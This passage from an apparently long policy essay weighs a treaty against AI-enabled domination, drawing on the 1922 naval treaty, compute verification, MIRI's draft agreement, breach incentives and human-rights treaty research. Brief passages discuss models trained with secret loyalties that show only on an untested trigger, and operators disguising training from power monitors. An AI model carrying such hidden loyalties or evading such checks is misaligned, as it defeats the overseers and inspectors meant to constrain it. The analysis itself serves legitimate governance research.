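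A compulsory tribunal for individual complaints might deter the United States and China from joining the treaty, since neither has accepted such complaints even under the ICCPR. An optional tribunal would attract more states but would not help the people who most needed it. Other governments could sue on their behalf if the treaty gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. Gambia sued Myanmar on behalf of the Rohingya under the Genocide Convention, and in 2022 the court rejected Myanmar's objection that Gambia had suffered no special injury.

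### Should the treaty cap power itself?

A state that obeyed all these clauses might still dominate its neighbours on Pettit's definition, because it would have the capacity to crush them. States have tried to limit such capacity directly. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total weight of each country's battleships and battlecruisers.

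The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks by offering to scrap 30 old or unfinished ships. These came to 846,000 tons, and in return he asked Britain to scrap 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000 (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Article IV of the treaty set the final limits at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7 (FCDO, 1924). Article V limited any new capital ship to 35,000 tons.

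Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. As the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains, the head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a lower limit could still help Japan by forcing the Americans to shrink their fleet. The United States could have outbuilt Japan in an unrestricted race. Japan also won a promise from the Americans and British not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

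The treaty allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage, but their fleets were not equally strong. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* counts 20 British capital ships under the treaty and 18 American ones. The Americans had more heavy guns, but one shot from every gun would total 142.6 tons for Britain and 135.3 for the United States. The treaty also set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers or submarines, and it didn't count aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less. Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to use the carrier exemption, which the powers ended in another treaty in 1930.

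An AI version could cap each state's share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose one state has 70 of the world's 100 units, everyone else has 30, and the treaty limits any state to 40%. If *a* is the leader's computing power, *r* is everyone else's and *s* is the maximum share, then

*a* ≤ *s* × *r* / (1 − *s*).

If *s* is 0.4 and *r* is 30, the leader could keep only 20 units. It would have to switch off 50, or wait until the others had grown from 30 units to 105. Its rivals could also lower its limit by building less or hiding what they built. Fixed totals, as in 1922, would avoid this problem, but better chips would soon make them obsolete, so the parties would have to keep renegotiating them.

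A cap on shares would mainly equalise how many AI workers each state could run and how fast it could do AI research. This would make it harder for one state to pull so far ahead that it could defeat all the others. But a state with software twice as efficient would get twice as much work from the same chips. The cap also wouldn't cover robots, weapons and models that a state had already trained. It's not clear whose share should include an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. 19FortyFive, a defence website, says the naval treaty benefited from battleships being "easy to define and hard to hide". A single data centre is hard to hide too, but its chips can switch quickly between ordinary work and training a weapon.

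A fixed ratio could favour either the leader or its rivals, depending on what would happen without it. It would protect a leader that was about to lose its advantage but hold back one that was about to pull away. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that enforceable limits on American AI companies would let other countries catch up with or overtake them. China might fear that a ratio would preserve the American lead, since current shares partly reflect American restrictions on selling it chips. Countries with almost no AI would do badly either way unless the treaty reserved a share for them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* avoids ratios by setting one ceiling on the computing power used to develop any AI system, but its purpose is to halt dangerous development rather than to balance power.

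A ratio between states would also do nothing to limit power within them. The naval treaty limited Japan's fleet but gave no protection to Koreans, who were under Japanese colonial rule. A president with an obedient army could dominate a country while staying well within its chip quota.

A cap inside each large AI power would address this more directly:

> No person, company or agency shall control more than one-fifth of the AI computing power in any party that has more than one-twentieth of the world's total.

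Bryson notes that authorities have historically acted against monopoly even when one company had only 10% of a market. In 1966, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains with a combined share of 7.5%. Breaking up the largest owners of computing power could slow useful research, because training the best models takes huge amounts of it. Companies could still pool computers for a particular project if each kept the right to withdraw its own. Five owners might obey the same president, so this cap could not replace the clauses on command and audits.

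The internal cap seems more promising than a ratio between states because it matches the danger better and governments already know how to break up companies. A ratio might still be useful between two rivals that are near parity and both fear losing a race, as Britain and the United States did when they signed the 1922 naval treaty. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, doubt that the political conditions behind that treaty exist today, though they were writing about nuclear weapons.

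### Amendment and withdrawal

> Two-thirds of the parties may update the technical limits for all parties. New protections bind only the parties that accept them, and nine-tenths of the parties may remove a protection. A party may leave with two years' notice and its legislature's consent, but not during an emergency or after an illegitimate seizure of power.

Kriebitz and Corrigan want a "living document" with general clauses that can cover new dangers, and a UN special rapporteur to watch for them. The Framework Convention is harder to update, because an amendment takes effect only once every party accepts it. Governments may dislike being bound by a vote they lost, but they accepted a similar rule in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing controls for all parties. The nine-tenths rule makes protections harder to remove than to add, without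 giving any one government a veto.

The Framework Convention is much easier to leave, since withdrawal takes effect between three and four months after notice. A leader planning a coup could wait that long. Two years is a long time in AI, and states will worry about having to keep their promises while a rival cheats. But they would not need to leave for that reason, because the law of treaties lets them suspend many of their obligations after a serious breach.

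Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards. But it expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. A long notice period would deny them that chance and give soldiers, judges and foreign governments time to react.

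## How compliance could be checked, and what checking costs

A leader who could break these rules unnoticed would have little reason to obey them. Verification is how parties check that the others keep an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it.

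Most research on verifying AI agreements is about training powerful models, which leaves large physical traces. But the clauses on surveillance, persecution and obedient armies are about how people use models, which leaves much less for an outsider to find.

### What inspectors can see

Chips are the easiest part of AI to track because so few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to their buyers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Chips already in use are harder to account for. *An International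 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

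Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a new model or running a finished one, which engineers call inference. During training, the chips draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed software to detect this cycle in readings from a meter on the site's power supply. When the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the software caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the readings were simulated, and other work with a similar power cycle can cause false alarms.

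For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took readings while it trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. This method needs physical access to the chips and probably inspectors permanently on site. Operators can disguise training from this method to some extent, but doing so slows the training or uses more computing power.

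Deployed models are harder to monitor because anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run one. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors can monitor all use of a model only if they know about every copy. Developers could keep a model inside a heavily guarded data centre and let inspectors monitor the data centre, but this wouldn't work for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

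How people use a model is the hardest thing to check. The same model on the same chips could summarise patients' records or search citizens' messages for signs of disloyalty, and a power meter would register inference in both cases. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping a data centre's network cables so that its operator could prove it had run nothing undeclared. The design deliberately does not check whether the declared work is allowed.

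Nuclear inspection is a common model for checking compliance with AI rules, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through its tools one by one. The comparison has limits because computing power has far more ordinary uses than bomb material, so a room full of chips, unlike plutonium at an undeclared site, usually isn't strong evidence of a violation.

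### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft that is an unusually detailed plan for checking an AI treaty. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft doesn't address the danger of some people dominating others, although Scher and colleagues hope a halt would leave time to deal with that too.

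The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (basic arithmetic steps, or FLOP). For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to hand over their code and give inspectors access to their data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations. These limits are strict, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

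Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Owners could keep their chips but would need approval to move them, and even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors could install cameras and power meters, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

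Better algorithms would undermine these limits. According to an estimate the draft cites, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, three years from now one H100 could do what sixteen can do today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong even if it were possible, so their draft restricts research instead. An international technical body would ban or monitor work on better general-purpose training methods and AI chips, but leave alone specialised research such as medical AI. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

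A regime like this could make it harder for one company or state to build a decisively stronger model in secret. It would do less to prevent secret loyalties. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million words of examples takes roughly 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the monitoring threshold. If that training were enough to instil a secret loyalty, nobody would have to report it. The draft also lets people keep running existing models, which a government could use to watch its citizens.

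### Surveillance needs fewer chips than training

Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. There are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds in 100 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

Now suppose that a government wants AI to read 10,000 tokens a day on each of 10 million people, roughly the population of Portugal. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 7,500 English words per person. The model has 100 billion active parameters, which are the numbers it uses to process each token. Assuming two operations per active parameter for each token, the daily total is

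2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10²² operations.

One chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, so the government would need about 580 chips.

This is a fiftieth of the number of chips for the training run, and they would draw about 400 kilowatts, compared with 20 megawatts. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably find a hidden site of this size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, so a system this small would fall outside its scheme.

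The estimate leaves out transcribing phone calls, writing reports and handling busy hours, which could multiply the number of chips needed. But the government could reduce that number by using a smaller model to discard harmless messages first, and it might not want to read everyone's messages. Watching 100,000 activists, journalists and opposition politicians would take about six chips, well below the 16 that MIRI's draft lets people keep undeclared. Reading the messages of 1.4 billion people would take about 81,000 chips, which would be easy to find, but a country that size has plenty of other reasons to own them.

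The comparison depends on the size of the training run. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290 chips for 100 days, which helps explain why the draft tries to track such small clusters. But even perfect tracking of chips would not reveal whether they were used for surveillance. The government could comply with MIRI's draft by declaring its 580 chips and truthfully reporting that they were running an existing model. Under a treaty that banned mass surveillance, inspectors would still have to distinguish those chips from 580 others answering tax questions.

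A good safeguard against secret training may be useless for limiting the power AI gives some people over others. Scher and Thiergart favour slow network connections between groups of chips, which would let each group run models but stop the groups from training a large one together. AI surveillance only requires running models, so it could continue.

Some of the other clauses would be easier to check. Inspectors could count an army's drones, watch an exercise to see how many officers must approve an order, and ask a ministry for its contracts with AI suppliers. These checks are far from perfect, because software can change as soon as the inspectors leave.

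### Logs, audits and whistleblowers

An agency that had to log every search might alter its log or leave searches out. Cryptography can expose alterations. Each evening the agency would send an outside body a short code calculated from that day's log, and if anyone changed the log later, the code would no longer match it. To look for omissions, inspectors could compare the computing that the logged searches should have needed with what the agency's chips could have done. Researchers call this compute accounting and have mostly proposed it for training AI models. The comparison would be imprecise, and if the agency had 580 chips, an unexplained 1% of their time would be enough to watch 100,000 people.

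Auditors could pick searches at random and check whether a court had approved each target. They could also give the system invented profiles to see whether criticising the president raised a person's risk score. They would need to know that this was the system the agency used. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that can confirm which model is there, though they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a powerful state. The tests could also miss a hidden loyalty that appears only in response to a signal the auditors never tried.

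Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. People can reveal a system's purpose, which can't be learned from a power meter. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat, while those that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

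China's surveillance of Xinjiang became better known partly because outsiders obtained software and documents. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of an app that police used to report people to a central system. Leaked documents published later that year showed the system had flagged more than 24,000 people as suspicious in one week of 2017.

MIRI's draft offers strong protection to whistleblowers. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families, cancels any contract that requires them to keep quiet, and has governments offer them asylum. A treaty on AI-enabled power could copy most of this, but it would need to cover more kinds of disclosure. The draft protects people who report breaches of its own rules or serious risks of human extinction, so an engineer who exposed the persecution of a religious minority might not be protected.

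Whistleblowing also works less well when few people know the secret. East Germany, a country of 16 million, had about 91,000 secret police employees when the Berlin Wall fell. An AI system that read the messages of 10 million people might need only a few dozen technicians, and the ruler could choose them for their loyalty. A treaty could restore some of the risk of exposure by requiring staff from several institutions to see the logs.

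### Secrecy and privacy

The checks that would reveal the most about domination are the most intrusive. A rival learns relatively little from the number of chips in a known data centre. But a rival who read an intelligence agency's search logs would learn which foreign spies it was hunting, and could see the private messages of the people the treaty is supposed to protect. A foreign inspector who studied how a country's drones respond to orders might learn how to defeat them.

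Earlier arms treaties limited what inspectors could see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could wait outside certain former missile factories and weigh or scan vehicles as they left, but they could not go inside. These checks were useful because missiles are large and have to leave by road, but they would not detect a list of dissidents sent over an ordinary internet connection.

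In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) proposes having software inspect the secrets instead. He describes confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that lets two parties agree on a program, run it on one party's private data and share only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each party kept its data hidden from the others. A treaty body might use the same method to check that every logged search had a valid court order, without any inspector seeing a name.

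The agency could still feed the program a false log. To prevent this, Harack proposes having the original computers produce codes that identify their data, then later checking the data against those codes in a neutral data centre that both sides guard. He warns that it might be foolhardy to rely on today's confidential computing if the United States or China tried hard to break it. His more secure system would take a few years to develop.

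For now, foreign inspectors could count chips and check for banned training, while domestic judges and auditors read the sensitive logs and publish what they find. This arrangement would protect most secrets and should work reasonably well in a country with independent courts. It would fail under a ruler who controlled the judges. Outsiders would then have to rely on leaks, exiles and their own intelligence agencies.

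### Inspection as a source of power

Anyone who knows where all the chips are and can switch them off has power over everybody who depends on AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

MIRI's draft would give most of this power to the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council and would decide whether to admit anyone else. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body, which would have to give both of them everything it learned. The council could also amend the agreement without a vote of the other parties. One proposed check would let the council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify how their owners used them. The United States and China could agree to cut off Kenya's AI, and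 Kenya would have no vote. On the democratic view of domination, Kenya would need a share in that decision.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspected site at short notice. The council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of themselves. Any other country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, an inspection that one party requests instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it.

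An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread power more widely. Its council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and a majority could approve a challenge inspection. A conference with one vote for each party would set overall policy. This design is fairer to small states, but a majority could abuse inspections to learn a rival's secrets, and the United States and China might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues argue that their smaller council reflects who leads in AI and can adapt faster.

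Inspection could also give governments more power over their own citizens. To enforce MIRI's draft treaty, officials would need to know who owned clusters of chips and which researchers had the skills to break the rules. An autocrat could imprison an inconvenient scientist under a vague ban on dangerous research and cite the treaty as justification.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, which they propose to reduce through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. They think the current path is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This comparison is persuasive if such a system is likely to arrive soon, but much less so if it is far off.

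A treaty aimed only at preventing domination could work with less intrusive powers. It would not need to ban research or track small private clusters, and could focus on large data centres, armies and security agencies. It could forbid governments to use inspection records for anything except checking compliance, and require every inspection request and its outcome to be published. It should also put different bodies in control of the chip register and any remote off-switch.

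## Whether states would keep such a treaty

Inspectors can show that a government has broken a treaty but cannot make it stop. Whether governments would keep a treaty on AI-enabled power depends largely on what they would lose by breaking it, which is very little for some of the most important clauses.

### What treaties have achieved

States have made more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) found 224 statistical studies of treaties among more than two countries in a search of 24,096 records. It pooled the results of the 82 better studies, which covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on human rights, security,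 the environment, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

The team also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. This is bad news for a treaty on AI-enabled power, which would rely heavily on complaints, audits and published inspection records.

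But the finding on enforcement may be partly misleading, because states that accept sanctions may be the ones that already meant to comply. The review also left out treaties between two countries, including the American–Soviet arms agreements, which are probably the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China.

Even the favourable findings about trade treaties are open to doubt. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, reran 94 analyses from 16 studies. Membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor appeared to affect 34% of outcomes that have little or nothing to do with it, when chance alone should produce about 5%. A low-impact treaty on trade in endangered species produced similar false positives. Countries that join treaties differ from those that don't in ways that aren't captured in the data, and this can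 make a treaty look better or worse than it is.

The closest precedents for the clauses on surveillance, persecution and the right to leave are human rights treaties. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) studied genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after she allowed for influences such as wealth, war and democracy, she found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better conduct, and several whose ratification seemed to be associated with worse conduct. In full democracies, however, ratification did appear to be associated with better conduct.

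Hathaway did not conclude that the treaties cause abuse. Governments with worse records may be more eager to ratify, or ratifying may bring more of their abuses to light. But she thought ratification could sometimes do harm by relieving pressure on a government, which gets credit for a promise that few people check. A ruler who signed a ban on using AI to persecute people could likewise answer critics by pointing to the treaty while continuing the persecution.

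Her results also depend on how researchers measure abuse. Many studies score countries using annual reports by monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors now look harder, look in more places and count more acts as abuse, so a country could treat people better and still get the same score. Fariss corrected for this in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) and found that ratification is associated with more respect for rights.

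In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), Cingranelli and Filippov objected that Fariss's scores give heavy weight to rare mass killings and little to more common abuses such as torture. They got similar improving trends when they replaced the data on lesser abuses with random numbers (*Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*). Fariss stood by his conclusion in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019). In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (2022), Arnon, Haschke and Park tested where the bias enters by training software to predict scores from the wording of the reports and running an experiment on the people who do the scoring. The scorers appeared consistent, so the bias probably comes from how monitors investigate and write. This supports Fariss's premise, but it doesn't establish that his correction is the right size.

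AI-enabled repression would probably involve more spying and imprisonment than massacre. If the improvement Fariss found is mostly a decline in massacres, it gives little reason to expect a treaty to protect a dissident whose government uses AI to read her messages.

### Reciprocity

Arms control treaties give each side a selfish reason to comply, which human rights law mostly does not. If one power builds forbidden missiles, its rival can build some too, and both know in advance that the first power may end up no safer than before.

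A government that abuses its own people does not directly harm other states, so they have little incentive to police it, as Hathaway points out. Retaliation in kind would also make no sense. If China persecuted a church, the United States would not respond by persecuting its own churches, and China would have no reason to mind if it did.

States could answer breaches of some clauses in a treaty on AI-enabled power by doing the same thing back. These include a cap on computing power and the rule on notice before cutting off foreign users. They could not do this for the bans on mass surveillance and persecution. The clause that stops one person from commanding an army of robots lies in between. Neighbours have good reason to fear such an army, and rulers have good reason to want a rule that also protects them from their own generals, but no president would answer a foreign breach by giving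 a single general control of the army at home.

States can punish abuse in other ways, for example by restricting trade. In 2020 the European Union responded to political repression in Cambodia by withdrawing tariff preferences from about a fifth of the country's exports to the EU. Cambodia's government kept the main opposition party banned anyway. Punishing the United States or China would cost other states far more, and either country could retaliate.

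### When a breach pays

Reciprocity may also fail between rivals if a breach could win the whole contest. Suppose two powers have agreed to a cap on AI capabilities and decide each year whether to keep to it. If both comply, each gets 3 that year. If both breach, they enter an expensive and dangerous race, and each gets 1. A state that breaches alone gets 5. Each state values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year, so a steady payoff is worth ten times its yearly amount, and permanent mutual compliance is worth 30 to each state.

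If a breach always led the other side to breach from the next year on, breaching would be worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, far less than complying.

Now suppose that a breach wins permanent dominance with probability *q*, which gives the winner 5 every year, and otherwise leads to mutual breach. The breach is then worth

5 + 0.9 × [50*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 14 + 36*q*.

Complying is the better choice only while 14 + 36*q* is less than 30, or *q* is below about 0.44. The payoffs are invented, but the problem is real, because retaliation deters a state only if the other side will still be able to retaliate. The decision depends on leaders' estimate of *q*, even if that estimate is wrong. In May 2026 the policy analyst Aalok Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers saw AI as "a winner-takes-all race", which in this example means a high *q*.

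The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of compliance | Value of a breach | Compliance pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 + 36*q* | 0.44 |
| The other side has a 30% chance of catching the breach before it gains anything | 30 | 12.8 + 25.2*q* | 0.68 |
| A breach that fails to win dominance costs a further 14 in penalties | 30 | 50*q* | 0.60 |
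| Shared benefits raise the yearly payoff of mutual compliance to 4 | 40 | 14 + 36*q* | 0.72 |
| Each year there is a 5% chance that the rival breaks out and leaves this state with nothing | 20.7 | 14 + 36*q* | 0.19 |
| The leader values next year at only 0.6 of this year | 7.5 | 6.5 + 6*q* | 0.17 |

Early detection greatly strengthens the incentive to comply. The table assumes that a state caught in time gets only the payoff of mutual breach, 10 in total. If the chance of being caught in time rose to 50%, a state would do better to comply than to breach at any *q* below 100%.

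Late detection is much less useful. Even if dominance were impossible, a breach that stayed hidden for seven years would be worth 30.9, slightly more than compliance. Secret breaches can last that long. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme that violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it only in 1992.

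Penalties deter a state least when it is most tempted to break the treaty, because nobody can punish a state that has already won. If *q* were 0.9, the penalty for failure would have to exceed 164, more than five times the value of permanent compliance. It would be better to act before any state has won, for example by stopping chip deliveries as soon as a state turns inspectors away.

Benefit-sharing gives states a reason to comply even when they think nobody is watching. The parties could share medical discoveries or the income from AI, and a state that cheated would risk losing its portion. But sharing chips or advanced models could help a rival break out, which raises *q*. Drafters should therefore prefer benefits with no military use.

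The last two rows show how a treaty could unravel. A small yearly risk that a rival will break out makes compliance much less valuable, so each side's suspicion gives it a reason to cheat first. Inspections that reassure honest states are therefore useful even if they never catch anyone. The example treats a state as one decision-maker, but an impatient leader's interests can differ from the country's. A president who must leave office next year may care little about the country's payoffs in ten years, and would personally collect much of the gain from a successful coup.

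### Leaving openly

A state that no longer wants to comply can also withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit rules of earlier treaties. Several arms treaties let a party leave if "extraordinary events" jeopardise its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many governments do not recognise its withdrawal, but it tested a nuclear bomb three years later. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, without formally withdrawing. The treaty has since expired.

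These cases suggest that exit rules rarely stop a determined state from leaving. They can still give other states time to prepare. In the example, a state that gives notice before racing ahead loses the advantage of surprise, so a state seeking dominance would rather cheat than withdraw. Withdrawal clauses are mainly useful to states that fear another state is getting ahead.

Finke designs an exit rule for a treaty in which China and the NATO countries have capped the computing power used to train AI and none of them can switch off another's chips. He thinks they would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which are especially valuable if they still gain from trading with one another. But a country outside the treaty might get enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends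 letting parties leave on four months' notice. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

Four months is far shorter than the two years suggested earlier for a treaty on AI-enabled power, but the two periods suit different dangers. A state may need to respond quickly to a foreign rival, but that rival gives it no urgent reason to persecute a religious minority. A treaty could therefore allow a quick exit from its limits on computing power and a slow one, or none, from its protections for people. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a withdrawal rule that might help. A party must give twelve months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice ends, it remains bound until the war is over. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so no state with much to gain by leaving has tested the rule.

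Finke also asks when a cap should end. He recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. None of the treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is fulfilled. One of his worries about fixed end dates is that companies confident that the agreement won't be renewed would spend its last years preparing to race.

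In the repeated game, a known expiry date also gives states a reason to breach early. Nobody can retaliate after the last year, so breaching in that year yields 5 instead of 3. But if both sides expect a breach in the last year, they have nothing to lose by breaching the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments are less strictly logical than this, and the chance of renewal would help. Still, expiry makes more sense for a cap meant to allow time for safety research than for protections against domination, which people would need even if the research succeeded.

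### An enforcer without a veto

If states can't rely on one another to punish a breach, they could create a body to do it. They considered something like this for nuclear weapons in 1946. That January, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons while sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Five months later, the United States, Britain and Canada backed a plan to give an international organisation exclusive control of atomic power, from raw materials to power plants (Chesterman 2021, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*).

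The plan was named after the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, who insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories to an authority where it expected America's friends to hold a majority. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states destroy their bombs first, settle the controls later and keep the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

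The veto was probably not the only obstacle. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any plan that stopped him. But the plan also required the weaker side to give up its chance of catching up before the stronger side gave up anything. An American proposal to cap AI would look similar from Beijing. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation brushed aside American worries about runaway AI and turned to American export controls. The two governments have since opened the dialogue described earlier, but neither has offered to obey an outside body.

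The United States also dislikes enforcers it cannot control. Under WTO rules, a government that loses a case cannot block the ruling on its own, which may be one reason trade treaties work better than others. But the United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has kept it from hearing new cases since 2019.

The nuclear regime that states eventually accepted was much weaker than Baruch's. In 1953, President Eisenhower suggested that countries could get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the pursuit of a bomb. As Chesterman explains, this bargain became the basis of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded four years later. The agency inspects and reports, but it leaves punishment to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. Only a handful of states have nuclear weapons today, so the bargain has arguably done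 well. But it let the strongest states keep their arsenals. A treaty against AI-enabled domination would have to bind those states too, because they are the most able to dominate everybody else.

The United States and China are unlikely to join a treaty unless they can veto its enforcer, which would then be unable to restrain them. The most realistic solution is to have no central enforcer. If a party shut inspectors out for thirty days, the treaty could allow every other party to stop selling it chips and suspend its share of the benefits, without a vote that anyone could veto. But the penalty would depend on other states' willingness to impose it, and they might well be too frightened of the United States or China to try.

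### What a treaty could still do

Foreign governments can press a state to keep a treaty, but the political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that much of the pressure comes from the state's own citizens. A treaty can put a neglected issue before parliament, give lawyers an argument in court, and give activists a promise to hold their government to. Japan passed an equal employment law in 1985, weeks before it ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women. The law did little more than ask employers to try to treat women equally in hiring and promotion, but women's groups kept pressing, and parliament made those duties binding in 1997.

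Simmons found that treaties matter most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people have a reason to organise and some chance of success. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, are more pessimistic and think governments often ratify treaties for show. But they too conclude that civil society can use the growing legitimacy of human rights to improve how governments act.

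This kind of pressure depends on judges who can rule against the government and activists who can meet without the police knowing. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could remove both. The treaty would therefore be most useful before anyone had seized power, by putting limits on surveillance and military command into domestic law while courts could still enforce them.

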